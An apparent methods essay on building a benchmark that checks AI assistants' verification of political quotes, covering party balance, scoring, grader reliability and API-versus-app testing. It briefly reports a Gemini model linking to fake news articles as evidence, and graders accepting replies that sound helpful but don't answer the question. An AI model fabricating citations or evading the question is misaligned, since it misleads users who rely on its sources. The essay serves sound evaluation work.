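Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called Paired Prompts, which gives a model two requests on the same political topic from opposing perspectives, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. The 1,350 pairs covered 150 topics and included requests for persuasive essays and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model engaged equally well with both requests, acknowledged opposing views, and refused to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

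The pairing also works for quotes. Researchers could match a Democratic and a Republican senator who each made an embarrassing remark in a floor speech in the same month. For fabricated quotes, they could attribute the same sentence to both senators, as long as it would be equally plausible from either. The refusal score also applies, since an assistant that checks quotes for one party and declines for the other is clearly unfair.

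The test should measure the assistant's error rate on quotes from each party and compare the two. It should check accuracy as well as even-handedness, because an assistant that called every genuine quote fake would treat both parties equally. Acknowledging opposing views is a poor measure here. It may improve an essay on healthcare, but a reply confirming that a senator said a sentence usually doesn't need it. If the assistant wrongly called 10% of one party's genuine quotes fake and 20% of the other's, a test with 200 genuine quotes from each party would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

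A gap between parties could also come from the search. If one party holds the White House, archives may cover its leaders' remarks more thoroughly, so researchers should also match quotes by the quality of the record. Existing bias tests may miss this problem. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, for example, leaves out behaviour tied to web search because separate systems find and select the sources.

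### What to measure

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | Answers that match the answer key, out of all quotes |
| False debunks | Genuine quotes called fake, out of all genuine quotes |
| Fabrications passed as real | Invented quotes confirmed, out of all invented quotes |
| Abstentions | "I can't tell" answers, with separate counts for quotes the evidence can and can't settle |
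| Calibration | How often answers with the same stated confidence are right |
| Exact wording | Quotations in the reply that match the record word for word |
| Citation support | Links that work and contain what the reply attributes to them |
| Stability | Right answers kept after a baseless objection, and wrong ones corrected after a good one |

Measuring calibration takes some care because assistants mostly express confidence in words. Asking for a percentage might change how the assistant answers. Graders can instead group replies by phrases such as "almost certainly" and "probably" and check how often the replies in each group are right.

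Graders should check the exact wording of every quotation in a reply, including any the user didn't ask about. They should also record how many links lead to a primary record, because links to fake articles can pass a check for citation support. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

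Testing whether a model's answer is stable requires a second user message, which Anthropic's test doesn't include. After each answer, researchers can make two copies of the conversation, one where the user just says the answer is wrong and one where the user supplies a transcript. They should report both results.

### An example with 100 quotes

Suppose a small test has 40 genuine quotes, 20 altered ones, 20 fabricated ones and 20 that nobody can resolve, and that two systems search equally well. When a search fails, system A labels the quote fake, while system B reports that it found no record.

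| Quotes | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 genuine | 30 confirmed, 10 called fake | 30 confirmed, 10 "no record found" |
| 20 altered | 12 caught, 8 passed as real | 12 caught, 8 passed as real |
| 20 fabricated | 20 called fake | 20 "no record found" |
| 20 unresolvable | 20 called fake | 20 "no record found" |
| Right answers | 62 | 62 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 38 | 8 |
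| Score with three points off per error | −52 | 38 |

"No record found" is the right answer for the 20 unresolvable quotes. For the 10 genuine and 20 fabricated quotes that system B couldn't find, it counts as an abstention and scores zero. Both systems gave 62 right answers, so they would tie on a test that counted only those. If each error loses three points, the penalty that corresponds to a 75% confidence threshold, A scores 62 − 114 = −52 and B scores 62 − 24 = 38.

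System A has an advantage that the total doesn't show. It calls a quarter of the genuine quotes fake, but it identifies all 20 fabrications, while B identifies none. Someone who asks about a fabricated quote gets a more useful answer from A, although A would have said the same about a real quote it couldn't find.

Leaving out the unresolvable quotes could reverse the ranking. A would then have 62 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and B would have 42 right, 8 wrong and 30 abstentions. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, A would score 44 and B would score 34, and A would stay ahead for any penalty below two points. A benchmark that leaves out unresolvable quotes and penalizes mistakes lightly therefore rewards guessing.

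Suppose system C improves on B by also labeling a quote fake when a complete transcript of the occasion doesn't contain it or when it can trace the quote to a satire account. If C identifies 12 of the fabrications and wrongly rejects one genuine quote, it has 74 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 17 abstentions, for a score of 47. It could wrongly reject up to three genuine quotes and still score higher than B.

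A hundred quotes are too few to compare real products. Ten false debunks among 40 genuine quotes would be consistent with a true rate of about 14% to 40%. With 400 genuine quotes, the number needed to compare parties, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

### Quotes nobody can settle

Some of the 20 unresolvable quotes are presumably fake, so system A was probably right about a few of them by luck. The test still marks those answers wrong because the system had no good evidence for them. Nobody knows what the official said in these cases, so the answer key has to describe what the evidence can show.

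People will disagree about some of those labels. When a second group of annotators judged 100 AVeriTeC claims, agreement reached a kappa of 0.619, which implies matching verdicts about 71% of the time. During the main annotation, AVeriTeC discarded any claim that still had conflicting verdicts after a second round. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes some of the hardest cases.

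A quote test could keep unresolvable quotes by having two checkers search separately for a fixed time, perhaps two hours per quote. Each would list the places they searched and the record that would settle the question. If neither finds that record, the quote counts as unresolvable. If they find a recording but disagree about what it shows, as with the apostrophe in Biden's "garbage" remark, the answer key should accept any answer that describes the dispute accurately.

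An assistant may also find a record that both checkers missed. Graders should check the evidence behind a surprising verdict before marking it wrong, and correct the key if the assistant was right. They should repeat the search before each new round, because a recording can surface months after a speech.

### Keeping answers out of the search results

Once a fact-checker publishes a verdict, an assistant can copy it. AVeriTeC's annotators could search only for pages dated before the claim, but the search engine's dates were sometimes wrong. About 6% of the answers in the development set still came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

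AVeriTeC also provides roughly 1,000 saved web articles for each claim. With a fixed collection like this, researchers can give every model the same evidence, remove a transcript, or repeat the test a year later. But they can't use it to measure how well a consumer product searches the live web, so a quote test also needs a version with live search.

In the live version, models can legitimately use an existing fact check, but that is a different skill from finding and reading the primary record. Researchers can ask about a quote before and after a fact check appears, as in Full Fact's earlier trial, and report the two scores separately.

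The test's answers can also leak. Full Fact promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish its results in full, and the first report's appendix contains the questions and model answers. Readers can use these to check the grading, but chatbots may also find them in a search. Researchers testing quote verification could publish each batch of quotes after using it and write a new batch for the next round. They could keep some quotes unpublished and reuse them to compare rounds, though the companies would receive even these as soon as researchers typed them into a chatbot.

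### Graders and products

One round of 1,000 quotes, three phrasings and five products produces 15,000 answers, too many for people to grade in full. Anthropic's results with automated graders are encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades for even-handedness matched GPT-5's 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1's 94% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

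But models can agree and still be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader with this weakness might accept three paragraphs about a senator's career when the user asked whether she said a particular quote.

Small grading errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an assistant calls 2% of genuine quotes fake, and the grader misreads 5% of the other replies as doing the same. The measured rate would be about 7%, more than three times the true one. People should therefore read every reply that the grader marks as a false debunk or a confirmed fabrication, plus a random sample of the rest to find errors it missed. Software can check exact wording without a model's judgement.

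It also matters who runs the grader. The co-founder of Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots' news answers, complained that AI companies are "essentially grading their own homework", according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Forum AI graded answers with its own model, built with input from outside experts. An independent company's grader avoids the conflict of interest, but it can also misread answers, so it needs the same checks by people.

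The last difficulty is testing the product people use. Researchers can practically ask thousands of questions through an API, but its answers can differ from the app's. Full Fact's trial used ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through their APIs without specifying a version, so nobody could repeat it exactly. Anthropic's comparison gave Claude, Grok and Llama their usual system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that these prompts can noticeably affect the results.

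Researchers could run every question through the API and record the exact model version, instructions and search settings. On the same day, they could enter 100 randomly chosen questions into the consumer apps by hand, using new accounts. Because answers vary, they should ask each of these questions several times in both the app and the API. If the app's answers differ from the API's no more often than repeated API answers differ from each other, the API results are a reasonable substitute for the app. If they differ much more often, the researchers should report the API results as a test of the model alone.
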